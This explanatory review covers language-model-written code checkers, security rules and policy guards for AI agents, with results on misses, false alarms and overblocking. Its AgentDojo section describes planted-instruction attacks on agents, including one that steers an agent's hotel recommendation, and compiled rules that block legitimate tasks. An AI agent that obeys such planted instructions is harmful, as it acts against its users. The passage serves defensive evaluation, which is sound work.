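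AWS already has the traffic to estimate how many attacks its rules miss. For the Jira rule, its engineers could examine requests to the vulnerable page that the rule didn't flag. Suppose the rule correctly flags 300 attacks and leaves 1,700 other requests to that page unflagged. If the engineers label a random 100 of the 1,700 and find five attacks, the rule has probably missed about 85, for a recall of about 78%. Such a small sample would leave a lot of uncertainty, but it could reveal a kind of attack that neither the rule nor the model's tests covered.

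This approach only works once attackers have started to exploit the flaw. Until then, AWS has to rely on the examples in the flaw's description, the model's tests and its own engineers' judgement. It could repeat the check as attacks appear, and revise the rule if it missed any.

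## Code checkers written from past bug fixes

A static checker looks for mistakes in source code without running it. Each checker usually targets one kind of mistake, such as using memory after releasing it. Past bug fixes are a useful source of new checkers because each fix provides two versions of the code, one with the bug and one without. The pair also serves as a test that a person created, unlike the model-written requests that test Amazon's web-attack rules.

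*KNighter* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which a language model writes a checker from a single fix to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. One such fix involves devm_kzalloc, a function that reserves memory for a device driver. If no memory is available, the function returns a null pointer, and using that pointer can crash the system. One driver used the pointer without checking it, and the fix added the check. The function appears more than 7,000 times in the kernel, so having a model read every use would be expensive. The checker written from this fix found three new bugs of the same kind.

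### From a fix to a checker

KNighter works as follows:

1. The model reads the fix, the developer's explanation and the full function that the fix changed, and describes the bug pattern.
2. It writes a plan for detecting the pattern.
3. It writes the checker as an add-on to the Clang Static Analyzer, a tool that traces the paths a program could take. If the checker doesn't compile, the model gets up to five attempts to repair it.
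4. KNighter runs the checker on the affected files before and after the fix. The checker passes if it gives fewer warnings after the fix than before, and fewer than 50 remain.
5. KNighter runs the checker on the whole kernel. If it gives 20 or more warnings, a model examines five of them. If more than one looks false, the model revises the checker, up to three times. A revised checker must drop those false alarms and still pass step 4.

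If a checker fails step 4, the process starts over, for up to ten attempts per fix. Yang and colleagues call a checker "valid" if it passes step 4 and "plausible" if it also passes step 5.

The checker for devm_kzalloc tracks the pointers that this function returns. It marks a pointer as checked when the code compares it with null, and warns if the code uses an unmarked pointer. It also has to detect when two variables hold the same pointer, which is one of the harder parts.

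### What one pair can test

Code from before and after a bug fix makes a good test for a checker because the two versions are nearly identical. A checker that flags both versions fails, and so does one that flags neither. In Yang and colleagues' main experiment, 207 attempts produced checkers that compiled and ran, so a compilation test alone would have accepted them, but 173 flagged neither version and 34 flagged both.

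Running a checker on both the buggy and the fixed code can also expose mistakes the model made in writing the checker, even when it understood the bug. Wang, Li and Li (2026), in *TyPatch*, used KNighter to write 20 checkers from one fix for a missing null check, ten with GPT-5.5 and ten with Claude Opus 4.8. All 20 plans described the bug correctly and all 20 checkers compiled, but only two could distinguish the buggy code from the fixed code. One of the failed checkers stored its record of the pointer under one label and looked it up under another.

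However, the test covers only one example of the bug, which is also the example the model used to write the checker. Suppose a checker gives a warning whenever the statement immediately after a call to `allocate` uses the result:

```
/* before the fix: warning */
item = allocate(size);
item->count = 0;

/* after the fix: no warning */
item = allocate(size);
if (!item)
    return ERROR;
item->count = 0;

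/* the same bug elsewhere: no warning */
item = allocate(size);
total = total + 1;
item->count = 0;
```

This checker passes the test but misses the third case, because an unrelated statement comes between the call and the use. It is overfitted to one example, like a malware signature that matches only the sample it came from.

A real checker failed in a similar way. In *Beyond Compilation Feedback*, Yi, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model use extra information from the analyzer to revise draft checkers from KNighter. One revised checker gave 15 warnings on the code before the fix and none after it, a perfect result on the pair. The successful revision had added the name of a particular cleanup function. The checker missed the bug in all six buggy test programs that used an adapted version of that function, and missed it again when the researchers renamed the function.

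Testing a checker on small variations of a known bug is an easy way to find such gaps. For another fix, Yi and colleagues prepared 114 short programs with different names, sizes and loop conditions, 58 of them unsafe. The checker from KNighter's revision process caught 31 of the 58, although it had also failed the original pair. Yi and colleagues' revised checker caught all 58 and raised no false alarms, but they had used these programs while refining it, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar code.

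KNighter's test is also fairly loose. A checker that gives 45 warnings before the fix and 44 afterward would pass, even if the warning that disappeared had nothing to do with the bug. *QLCoder* (2025), in which a model writes searches for security flaws, uses a stricter test. The search must find the flaw in the old version and must not report it in the fixed one.

Revising a checker to remove false alarms can make overfitting worse. Each revision tends to narrow the checker, and KNighter only verifies that the revised checker still detects the original bug. A revision would pass even if the checker could no longer detect any other variant of that bug.

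### What the checkers found

Yang and colleagues tested KNighter on 61 fixes covering ten types of bug, using OpenAI's o3-mini, now an old model. KNighter produced valid checkers for 39 fixes, at an average cost of $0.24 per fix. The researchers attributed two of the 22 failures to a misunderstanding of the bug, seven to a bad plan and 13 to faulty code.

Twenty-six of the 39 valid checkers were plausible without changes. KNighter successfully revised 11 of the other 13 in 19 steps, for a total of 37 plausible checkers.

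The checkers have found 92 new bugs in the kernel, including some found by checkers written from a further 100 fixes for null-pointer bugs. Kernel developers have confirmed 77 of the bugs and fixed 57. The bugs had been in the kernel for 4.3 years on average, so the checkers found problems that people and existing tools had missed.

To estimate false alarms, the researchers had a model triage the plausible checkers' reports, then examined by hand the 90 that it labelled as bugs. They found that 61 were real and 29 (32%) were false. They traced the false reports to three causes:

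| Cause | False reports |
|---|---|
| The checker lost track of a condition, such as an earlier check on the pointer | 18 |
| The checker applied a correct pattern too broadly | 6 |
| The model's description of the bug was too imprecise | 5 |

The first two causes look like translation errors, since the model had described the bug correctly. But the triage model had also accepted all 29 reports, so a model looking directly at the code made the same mistakes.

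The 32% figure is for the checkers and the triage model combined. Without triage, false alarms were far more common. In a separate sample of 79 reports from the valid checkers, only seven were real bugs. When Wang and colleagues ran KNighter with GPT-5.5 on 38 of the original fixes, only 15 of the 4,804 untriaged reports were real. They were comparing KNighter with their own system, so they had an interest in the result. GPT-5.5 produced valid checkers for 27 of the 38 fixes, only one more than o3-mini had.

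Sixteen of the 37 plausible checkers reported nothing anywhere in the kernel. Perhaps nobody had made the same mistake elsewhere, or the checkers were too narrow to recognize it. KNighter treats fewer than 20 reports as a sign of quality, so a checker that can detect only the original bug easily passes that test. Testing checkers against other fixes for the same kind of bug could help settle the question. Yang and colleagues found at least six past fixes for unchecked devm_kzalloc pointers, so an auditor could write a checker from one and run it on the code as it was before each of the others.

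### How many bugs the checkers miss

Yang and colleagues measured misses only for the triage model. It kept all seven real bugs in the sample of 79 reports and discarded 50 of the 72 false alarms. Seven bugs are too few to establish a low miss rate, since a model that wrongly discards 35% of real bugs would still have a 5% chance of keeping all seven. The sample also contains only bugs that a checker had flagged, so it can't show how many the checkers missed.

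The researchers also ran Smatch, an established kernel checker written by experts, and it missed all of the real bugs that KNighter found. They didn't count the bugs that Smatch found and KNighter missed.

Results from Wang and colleagues' own system, TyPatch, allow a rough minimum estimate of how many bugs a similar method misses. In TyPatch, the model specifies only which object to follow, which events change the object's state and which state counts as a bug. A shared analyzer does the rest of the checking. Three models each wrote rules from the same 100 fixes, and together the rules found 559 different bugs in one version of the kernel.

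| Model that wrote the rules | Fixes with a rule, of 100 | Bugs found, of 559 | Bugs missed that another model's rules found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91 | 319 | 240 (43%) |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 74 | 384 | 175 (31%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 | 429 | 130 (23%) |

The true miss rates are higher if all three sets of rules missed some of the same bugs. GPT-5.5 wrote rules for the most fixes but found the fewest bugs, so the number of fixes with a rule is a poor guide to how many bugs the rules will find.

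Wang and colleagues also compared all 249 rules with the fixes behind them and judged that 236 preserved the essential meaning. The other 13 produced 340 reports, only one of which was a real bug, so comparing rules with their source fixes was a good way to find bad ones. But the faithful rules also raised mostly false alarms on other code, where only about 8% of their reports were real bugs.

### Checks written from a description

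Misses are easier to count when the rule already has tests. *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks* (Fakorede, Siddique and colleagues, 2026) used 113 checks from Android Lint, the standard static checker for Android apps. Each check came with a short description and its developers' tests. One of the checks is for random-number generators given a fixed starting value, which makes their output predictable.

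The models had to write each check from its description, without seeing the original code or the tests. The researchers had removed any check whose tests an empty program could pass. They compared three conditions, each with up to five model calls per check:

| Model | Description only, five separate attempts | With repair | With repair and reference material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61% | 81% | 85% |
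| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 66% | 75% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 38% | 50% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 32% | 50% | 57% |

In the first column, a check counts as a success if any of the five attempts passed every test. In the other two, the model revised its work after receiving error messages, including some from the hidden tests, so those tests were no longer fully independent of the checks. The researchers found no check that hard-coded the expected answers, but some may work better on the tests than on new code.

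Across all the repair conditions, 441 checks compiled but never passed their tests, and 87% of these missed problems they should have reported. Almost half (48%) reported nothing, and another 39% caught only some cases. KNighter's failed attempts were similar: of the 207 checkers that couldn't separate the two versions, 173 flagged neither. Without tests, a developer can't tell whether a check reports nothing because it is faulty or because the code has no mistakes.

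The 87% figure partly reflects what the tests could detect. They required a warning for each expected problem but checked for false alarms in only some of the harmless code. The study is therefore better evidence that misses are common than that false alarms are rare.

Reference material about Android Lint helped models write checks that compiled, but didn't make the compiled checks more likely to pass. More attempts didn't help much either. Sixteen of Gemini's checks still failed after five calls, and five more calls fixed none of them.

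Poor descriptions caused coverage gaps. While selecting the checks, Fakorede and colleagues rejected 22 because their descriptions left out behavior that the tests required. One description referred to naming rules on another website without stating them. The researchers rejected other checks because the tests also required separate checks. Even with repair and reference material, the models passed only 12% of the time on the rejected checks.

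### Assumptions written as code

KNighter relies on a model to discard false reports, and discarding a correct report by mistake hides a real bug. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, tested this risk on 200 warnings from two existing detectors about Android kernel drivers. Of these, 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms.

One of the 40 bugs shows how a model can go wrong. The code checks that a user-supplied number is no larger than 16, then uses it to control how many items to write into a 16-item list. The check looks sufficient but allows negative numbers, some of which become large positive numbers when the program converts them to a smaller format. An earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had both dismissed the warning.

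EVIDENT, a system by Li and colleagues, has the model write a harness rather than judge whether a warning is real. The harness is a small program that sets up the conditions needed to run the suspicious code. Eva, an existing analysis tool, then checks whether the error is possible for any value the inputs could take. EVIDENT discards a warning only if Eva rules out the error.

The model can still make a bad assumption when it writes the harness. It might limit the user's number to between 0 and 16. Eva would then correctly find no error in the harness, even though the real driver has one. But this assumption is now a line of code, so another program can find and reject it. EVIDENT checks that each numeric input keeps its full range, that the analysis reaches the suspicious operation, and that it doesn't skip part of the route there. If a check fails, the model has to repair the harness,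 and if it can't, EVIDENT keeps the warning.

The researchers compared EVIDENT with BugLens, a system in which a model makes the final decision, and with Codex, a coding agent that could search the kernel's source code:

| Model | Method | False alarms discarded, of 160 | Real bugs discarded, of 40 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 124 | 18 | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex, told to avoid misses | 123 | 11 | 76.0% |
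| GPT-5.5 | BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | EVIDENT | 98 | 0 | 69.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | BugLens | 132 | 17 | 77.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | EVIDENT | 94 | 0 | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | BugLens | 28 | 4 | 32.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | EVIDENT | 78 | 0 | 59.0% |

Every method that let a model decide discarded real bugs, but EVIDENT did not. With the three stronger models, EVIDENT was still less accurate overall because it kept more false alarms. Choosing a method by accuracy would therefore have favored those that discarded 11 to 18 of the 40 bugs.

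The benefit came from having other programs check the assumptions and make the final decision, not from writing the assumptions as code alone. When Li and colleagues let GPT-5.5 choose the input values and removed the checks on the harness, the system discarded nine real bugs, eight of them because the model had made the input ranges too narrow. Requiring full ranges reduced this to one, and restoring the checks as well reduced it to zero. When they kept the checked harnesses but let the model make the final decision after seeing Eva's results, it discarded four real bugs.

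This is good evidence for putting a model's assumptions into a form that a program can check. But even if the 40 bugs were independent, losing none of them would be consistent with a true loss rate of up to about 7%. They probably weren't independent, since 39 came from the same detector and from two groups of drivers. The researchers had also developed the checks on the same 200 warnings, although with harnesses from a different model. The checks look for three known kinds of mistake, so a harness could still leave out a real bug because of some other kind of mistake.

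## Company policies turned into limits on an agent's tool calls

Fixed rules can also stop an AI agent during a task. An agent acts by making tool calls, each of which names a function, such as `cancel_reservation`, and supplies its arguments, such as a booking number. A rule can inspect each call before it runs and allow or block it. Many companies already have written policies on what their staff may do for a customer, and a language model can turn these into rules.

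Much of the research uses a customer-service benchmark introduced in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025). The agent receives a written policy and tools for looking up and changing data, and talks to a customer played by another model. The benchmark scores airline and retail tasks mainly by comparing the final database with the correct one. The simulated customers are unreliable. Barres and colleagues found an error rate of 40% for the retail customers, with critical errors in 12% of cases.

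*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that the airline's policy document contains two warnings that the booking system doesn't check the document's cancellation rules. An agent that overlooks the policy can therefore cancel a ticket it should have refused to cancel.

### How NOMOS compiles a policy

NOMOS, the system that produced the over-broad rule about basic-economy flights, turns a policy into rules in four passes:

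1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. The model, gemma-4-26B, proposes candidate rules for each clause. No other pass uses a language model.
3. Ordinary code checks each candidate and repairs or rejects any that can't work.
4. Ordinary code saves the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence it came from, and lists every repair and rejection.

In the second pass, the model must choose from a fixed set of named conditions, such as `cabin_is_basic_economy` or `user_confirmed`, and specify which tools the rule should guard. People prepared 34 of these conditions for the benchmark's airline, retail and telecom tasks. For each one, they supplied the code that evaluates it, a list of the tools that can satisfy it, and a list of the arguments it reads. The third pass only compares these lists with the tools' published descriptions, which takes milliseconds.

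The model can only propose "block when this is the case", and the software works out the type of rule from the condition. In an earlier version, Yu and colleagues let the model write rules more freely, and some rules for one set of tasks were backwards and blocked what the policy allowed. They report that the closed vocabulary of prepared conditions ended this problem. However, a clause can't become a rule if none of those conditions expresses it.

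The second pass runs five times, and the majority vote applies to each combination of type, condition and tool. These runs produced 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for the retailer. After the checks, the vote and merging duplicates, ten airline rules and five retail rules remained.

### Rules that could never have worked

Of the 79 airline candidates, 29 (37%) had structural defects, as did 7 of the 53 retail candidates (13%). The defective candidates named real tools and looked sensible, but they would have blocked the wrong calls or none at all.

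| Defect | Airline, of 79 | Retail, of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tools needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Requires confirmation for lookups | 5 | 0 |
| Reads an argument that the tool lacks | 8 | 1 |
| Has a condition that no tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Applies to every tool and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 7 |

The most damaging defect came from a retail clause that requires the agent to identify the customer at the start of the conversation, by email address or by name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was logged in. This included the two tools that look up a customer by email or by name, which are the only tools that can log a customer in, so no conversation could have got past this point. The repair exempts only those two tools from the rule.

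The airline's policy requires the customer's explicit "yes" before the agent changes a booking. Five candidates applied this requirement to eight tools that only look things up or calculate, so a customer would have had to say yes before the agent could check a flight's status. NOMOS repairs the error by restricting confirmation rules to tools that change data.

A retail clause requires the agent to collect all the items to be changed into a list before making a call. The model attached this requirement to the tools for changing an order's address and payment method, which have no list of items to check. NOMOS removed those two tools from the rule.

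Five candidate rules for the airline blocked tool calls until the customer had logged in, although the airline has no login tool. NOMOS rejected these rules and those that applied to every tool.

The table counts candidates from five runs, so one misreading can appear several times and pass the vote. When Yu and colleagues switched off only the check for self-blocking rules, the faulty login rule won the vote and would have gone live. With every check and the vote switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function. With the vote and all the checks on, none of the emitted rules had these defects.

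No candidate named a tool that didn't exist. A reviewer who only looked for invented names would have found nothing wrong.

A more capable model made some of the same mistakes. Yu and colleagues had a frontier model, one of the strongest available, compile the airline policy for $1.02. Six of its 91 candidate rules read an argument that the tool lacked. One of its 15 finished rules required a login that the airline doesn't have, and it would have blocked every call because it applied to all 14 tools. NOMOS repeats most of its checks whenever it loads a file of rules, and these checks removed the faulty rule. With the remaining 14 rules, the agent completed 46.4% of airline tasks, compared with 47.6% with gemma's rules, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

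The checks run on one rule at a time, so two rules can both pass and still block each other. Yu and colleagues built such a pair from the vocabulary, and NOMOS loaded it without an error. The checks also can't detect when a rule differs in meaning from its clause, which is why the basic-economy rule passed.

### When a missing argument blocks everything or nothing

In NOMOS, when the data for a condition is missing, a rule that forbids a call under that condition lets the call through, and a rule that requires the condition blocks it. If a tool lacks the argument that the condition depends on, the data is missing on every call, so the first kind of rule never blocks the tool and the second kind always does. Someone will soon complain about a rule that blocks every call, but a rule that never blocks any may go unnoticed until it fails to stop something harmful.

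Yu and colleagues say the nine cases in the airline and retail candidates would have blocked calls permanently. Rules that silently failed to block calls appeared when they tested NOMOS on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the data an agent reads. Several rules checked `recipient`, but the email tool's argument was called `recipients`, and other guarded tools had no such argument. In AgentDojo's office-work tasks, five of the six rule-tool pairs never blocked anything. Attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time with those rules and 7.3% without any.

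NOMOS now compares the argument names after the vote. If they don't match, it switches to a broader condition that checks any argument naming a target, or drops the pairing if no broader condition exists. In tests with the workplace chat program Slack, this cut successful attacks from 15 of 105 to none. It also cut the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 57% to 14%, so correctly repairing a faulty rule can still make an agent much less useful.

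### Replaying rules before they go live

A rule can pass every structural check and still do the opposite of what the policy requires. Under the telecom policy, the agent must check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. An early version of NOMOS compiled this into a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

Yu and colleagues found this problem by testing the new rules on recorded conversations. They started with 456 telecom conversations in which the agent had worked without rules, kept the 96 in which it had completed the task, and checked which of the recorded tool calls the rules would have blocked. The payment rule blocked 47 of 49 payment requests (96%), but the same condition blocked none of the 44 calls to the tool that restores a suspended phone line. Deleting the whole rule would have removed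 a useful limit, so the repair should change only how the rule applies to the payment tool.

Replay takes little compute because the recordings already exist and the rules are deterministic, so no model has to write tests or judge the results. But it is an imperfect measure of false refusals for two reasons. First, an agent can complete a task even though one of its calls broke the policy, so some refusals in successful conversations are correct. Second, the recording continues unchanged after a refusal, whereas a live agent could ask the customer for confirmation and try again.

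NOMOS flags a pairing only if the pairing refuses at least 90% of the calls. None of the airline or retail pairings reached 90%. The confirmation rule for new bookings came closest, refusing five of six calls. Most of the refusals occurred because the agent had made a second change after a single "yes" from the customer.

A refusal rate below 90% is weak evidence that a rule is sound. Yu and colleagues set the threshold below 100% because the faulty payment rule had refused 47 of 49 calls, and that rule is the only one the method has caught. The basic-economy rule wrongly refused some cabin changes in the same recordings, but far too few to be flagged. Replaying successful conversations also can't expose a rule that never blocks anything, since its refusal rate is 0%. An auditor would have to replay known violations as well and count how many the rules let through.

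### Violations and completed tasks

Yu and colleagues ran gemma-4-26B as the agent in 250 airline conversations and 456 retail ones, with and without the compiled rules. They counted violations using a separate set of hand-written reference rules, because counting with the compiled rules would have found almost none by construction.

| | Airline, no rules | Airline, with rules | Retail, no rules | Retail, with rules |
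|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that change data | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Calls that broke the policy | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed with no violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The retail result is the clearer evidence that the rules worked, because the agent made almost as many changes as before and far fewer of them broke the policy. The small drop in completed tasks could easily be due to chance.

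On the airline tasks, the rules blocked 226 calls and the agent made only a third as many changes. The rise in completed tasks from 39.2% to 47.6% could also be due to chance. The agent also became more consistent, and its probability of completing a task three times out of three rose from 23% to 37%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

Some of the airline improvement may come from the agent doing less. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) classifies 24 of the 50 airline tasks as ones where the agent should refuse the customer's request. An agent that never changed a booking might complete up to 48% of the tasks, about the same as gemma with the rules. The pattern is stronger for Llama-3.3-70B, which Yu and colleagues tested with the same ten rules. Across 250 conversations, its calls that change data fell from 413 to 28, while its task completion rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. The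 overall score doesn't separately measure how well the rules work when the agent should act.

The violation rates also depend on how one reads the policy. The reference rules require a new "yes" before every change. If one "yes" can cover several changes the agent announced together, the rate falls from 36.8% to 2.6% for the airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% for the retailer. On that reading, the share of retail tasks completed without a violation rises only from 47.1% to 47.8%.

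Almost all the remaining violations came from coverage gaps. The three airline violations all involved baggage charges. Of the 40 retail violations, 26 broke clauses for which NOMOS had written no rule. These clauses cover where a refund may go, exchanging an item for itself, and looking up an order before acting on it. The other 14 broke the confirmation clause, 13 of them because NOMOS hadn't applied its confirmation rule to the tool that changes a customer's address.

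The compilation logs contain signs of such gaps. NOMOS drew candidate rules from only six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the twelve sections of the retail policy. Some of the remaining sections may contain nothing that a rule on tool calls could enforce, but they are an obvious place for a reviewer to start.

### Auditing the reference rules

Yu and colleagues first measured a retail violation rate of 3.3% with the compiled rules. After they audited the reference rules used for that measurement, the measured rate rose to 6.9%.

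They sampled 160 calls that change data, 60 of which the reference rules had classified as violations and 100 as compliant. They then had an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classify each call based on the full conversation up to that point. When the model was given only the clauses that the reference rules covered, its classifications matched theirs on 52% of the calls, about the rate expected by chance.

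That figure doesn't show which side was wrong, so the researchers checked each disagreement against the recorded facts, such as the booking time or the original payment method.

| Reason for the disagreement | Calls |
|---|---|
| The model was wrong about a recorded fact | 30 |
| The policy's wording allowed both readings | 43 |
| The reference rules missed a violation | 3 |
| Unresolved | 1 |

For example, the model had rejected cancellations of bookings made 23 hours earlier, even though the limit was 24 hours. If the researchers had treated its answers as correct, they would have added errors to the reference rules.

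The three missed violations were more useful. In one, the agent sent a refund to a card that was neither the original payment method nor a gift card. In the other two, it exchanged an item for the same item. The retail policy forbids both, but the reference rules only partly checked for them. Yu and colleagues added two rules and recounted all the retail conversations.

The corrected rules found about 20 more violations in each set of conversations. This raised the violation rate without the compiled rules only slightly, from 27.7% to 30.8%, but more than doubled the rate with them. The measured reduction therefore shrank from about eightfold to 4.5-fold. NOMOS had no rule for either clause, so its rules and the reference rules had been missing the same violations.

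Such an error matters more the better a rule set appears, because a few missed violations can be a large share of those that remain. All three missed violations were among the calls that the reference rules had passed as compliant. An auditor should therefore take a good part of the sample from calls that both the rules and the checker accepted.

Even the corrected rates are probably too low. When the model received the whole policy, it flagged 14 more calls under clauses that the reference rules don't cover, such as a change to a flight's destination. Other errors overcount violations. Ten of the 234 airline violations counted without the compiled rules were cabin changes that the policy allows.

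Outsiders can check part of this work because Yu and colleagues print every rule they enforced and have released the reference rules and the audit records. Their employer, a company called Corners, has kept the compiler private.

### The cost to legitimate work

On AgentDojo, the compiled rules stopped nearly all the attacks, but the cost to legitimate work varied enormously. The agent was again gemma-4-26B.

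| Tasks | Attacks that succeed, no rules | Attacks that succeed, with rules | Legitimate tasks completed, no rules | Legitimate tasks completed, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

Most of these rules check whether the user named the target of an action, such as the person to pay or the address to write to. In banking, the user has usually named the payee, or the payee already appears in the account's history. In Slack, a user might ask the agent to summarize an article that a colleague posted and send it to the team. The agent has to read messages to find the link, and planted instructions also reach it through messages. A rule that only checks whether the user named the link will block both the colleague's link and a planted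 one.

The losses for banking and travel could be chance, since they have only 16 and 20 tasks. The banking result may also be too favorable. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own, and they revised the banking policy after its first version blocked too many legitimate tasks.

Limits on tool calls have no effect on what an agent says. Four of the five successful attacks on the travel tasks only required the agent to recommend a certain hotel in its reply.

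### Conditions that the model writes itself

NOMOS depends on people to prepare the conditions. Other systems let the model write them as code, so it can express more of a policy but can also make more kinds of mistakes.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) designed AgentSpec, a language in which each rule has a triggering event, conditions to check, and a response such as stopping the agent or asking the user. They had OpenAI's o1, now an old model, write rules and the Python code for the conditions, and tested both on three kinds of agent.

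For a simulated household robot, the paper reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, but these labels may be wrong. The paper also describes the 95.56% as the share of risky cases in which a rule stepped in, which is normally called recall. The arithmetic supports this description, since there were 225 risky test cases and 215 of 225 is 95.56%. The rules would then have missed only about 4% of the dangerous actions, not the 29% implied by the reported recall. The 70.96% came from a comparison with safe versions of the tasks, and might be the share of those that the rules allowed. If so, the rules wrongly blocked about 29% of the safe versions, a serious problem that a reader who took the labels at face value could overlook.

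The individual mistakes are easier to interpret. Asked to prevent harm from pouring liquids, o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. The guideline it was given was vague, and Wang and colleagues recommend writing guidelines more precisely. Another rule was supposed to keep unsuitable objects off a hot stove, but it didn't classify a kettle full of wine as unsuitable.

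For an agent that runs code, the rules stopped 87% of risky programs. Some of the others got through because overfitted rules protected only the files and folders named in the examples. For self-driving cars, o1's rules prevented violations in five of eight traffic scenarios, while hand-written rules prevented them in all eight. One of o1's rules enforced a bad-weather speed limit only in the fast lane.

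These are mostly errors of meaning. A structural check like those in NOMOS would have passed the pouring ban, because the ban applies to a real tool and works exactly as written. Replaying the ban over ordinary household tasks would probably have exposed the error at once.

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's ToolGuard, which tests the code a model writes to enforce company policy. A model first links each part of the policy to the tools it concerns and writes examples of requests that comply with it or violate it. The system turns these examples into tests. A model then writes a Python function, called a guard, for each tool and revises the guard until it passes the tests or the attempts run out.

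Passing these tests doesn't show that a guard follows the policy, because a model wrote the examples too, as with Amazon's web-attack rules. If an example wrongly labels a request as compliant, the repair process will push the guard toward allowing it. ToolGuard's software page, *Policy adherence code generation for guarding AI agent tools*, tells users to review the examples and remove wrong ones before generating code. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that uses formal proof, also has people correct the rules a model drafts.

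Zwerdling and colleagues measured the difference with 61 tests they wrote by hand for the airline's policy. The best guards, written by GPT-4.1, passed 82% of the tests on average when people had linked the policy to the tools and 75% when GPT-4o had, though both models are now old. Results for individual tools ranged from 54% to 100%. GPT-4o found only 77% of the passages that applied to each tool, and its score fell further when the researchers added irrelevant policies to the document. If a passage isn't linked to a tool, the tool's guard can't enforce it and the guard's tests won't cover it.

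On 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids, the guards raised the agent's success rate from 45% to 68.5%. But those tasks mainly reward refusing, so a guard that blocked too much could still do well. Kang and colleagues later tested ToolGuard on all 50 airline tasks with three newer agents, using guards that GPT 5.4 wrote. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts.

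| Agent | Requests to refuse, no guards | Requests to refuse, with guards | Requests to carry out, no guards | Requests to carry out, with guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 75% | 88% | 19% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 100% | 50% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 79% | 23% | 12% |

The guards did the most harm to Claude, the best agent. Claude already refused nearly every forbidden request, so the guards could improve little, and they blocked legitimate changes it had been making correctly. Its overall score fell from 72% to 58%. A rule set that helps one agent may therefore hurt the agent that replaces it, even if the policy and the rules stay the same.

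Kang and colleagues attribute the blocking to guards that can't read the conversation. They estimate that about two-thirds of the airline's requirements concern things like whether the agent offered insurance or the customer said "yes", which don't appear in a tool's arguments. Zwerdling and colleagues describe guards that can read the conversation, so Kang and colleagues may have tested a different version. Kang and colleagues were also promoting their own alternative, in which a model reads the whole conversation before each change. It scored higher than ToolGuard with all three agents, but it is slower than a deterministic rule and its verdicts can vary.

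None of these blocking rules can detect when an agent never attempts an action the policy requires, a limit that Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) addresses this limit for an in-car assistant. One policy sentence requires the assistant to close any window that is more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. The system compiles this sentence into a rule that reads the window positions, finds any that are still too far open, and returns the exact calls the agent needs to add. If the software can't validate the arguments of a required call, it treats the requirement as advice.

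In a competition with 30 hidden tasks, the assistant succeeded in all three attempts on 16 tasks (53.3%), and the organizers' baseline did so on 15 (50.0%). Bouchekir and colleagues attribute the assistant's inconsistency partly to tasks for which the system had compiled no rule.

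## Agent policies checked by formal proof

Replaying recorded conversations tests a rule only on calls that agents have already made. A formal proof can show that a rule meets its specification, the precise statement of what the rule must do, for every possible input. But a language model now often writes the specification as well as the rule.

### A proof about refunds

Suppose a shop lets its agent refund customers who have returned an item, up to the price they paid. This function decides whether to allow a refund:

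```
def allow_refund(amount, paid, returned):
    if not returned:
        return False
    return amount <= paid
```

A specification for it has a precondition, which describes the inputs the function must handle, and a postcondition, which describes what must then be true of the result:

- Precondition: `amount` and `paid` are greater than zero.
- Postcondition: if the result is `True`, then `returned` is true and `amount` is no more than `paid`.

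The function can take two paths. If the customer hasn't returned the item, the result is `False`, and the postcondition holds because it only restricts results of `True`. If the customer has returned it, the result is `True` only when the amount is within the price paid, so the postcondition also holds. This proves the postcondition for every amount and price, which no set of tests could do. Programs called verifiers can work through such proofs automatically.

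A function that always returned `False` would also meet this postcondition, since it would never allow a refund. Requiring the result to be `True` exactly when both conditions hold would exclude that function. This stricter postcondition rules out wrongly blocked refunds as well as wrongly allowed ones.

### Proving a harmful rule correct

Now suppose that the model writing the specification overlooks the words "up to the price they paid". The stricter postcondition becomes "the result is `True` exactly when `returned` is true", and this function meets it:

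```
def allow_refund(amount, paid, returned):
    return returned
```

The proof is valid, and the rule allows a $5,000 refund on a $50 order.

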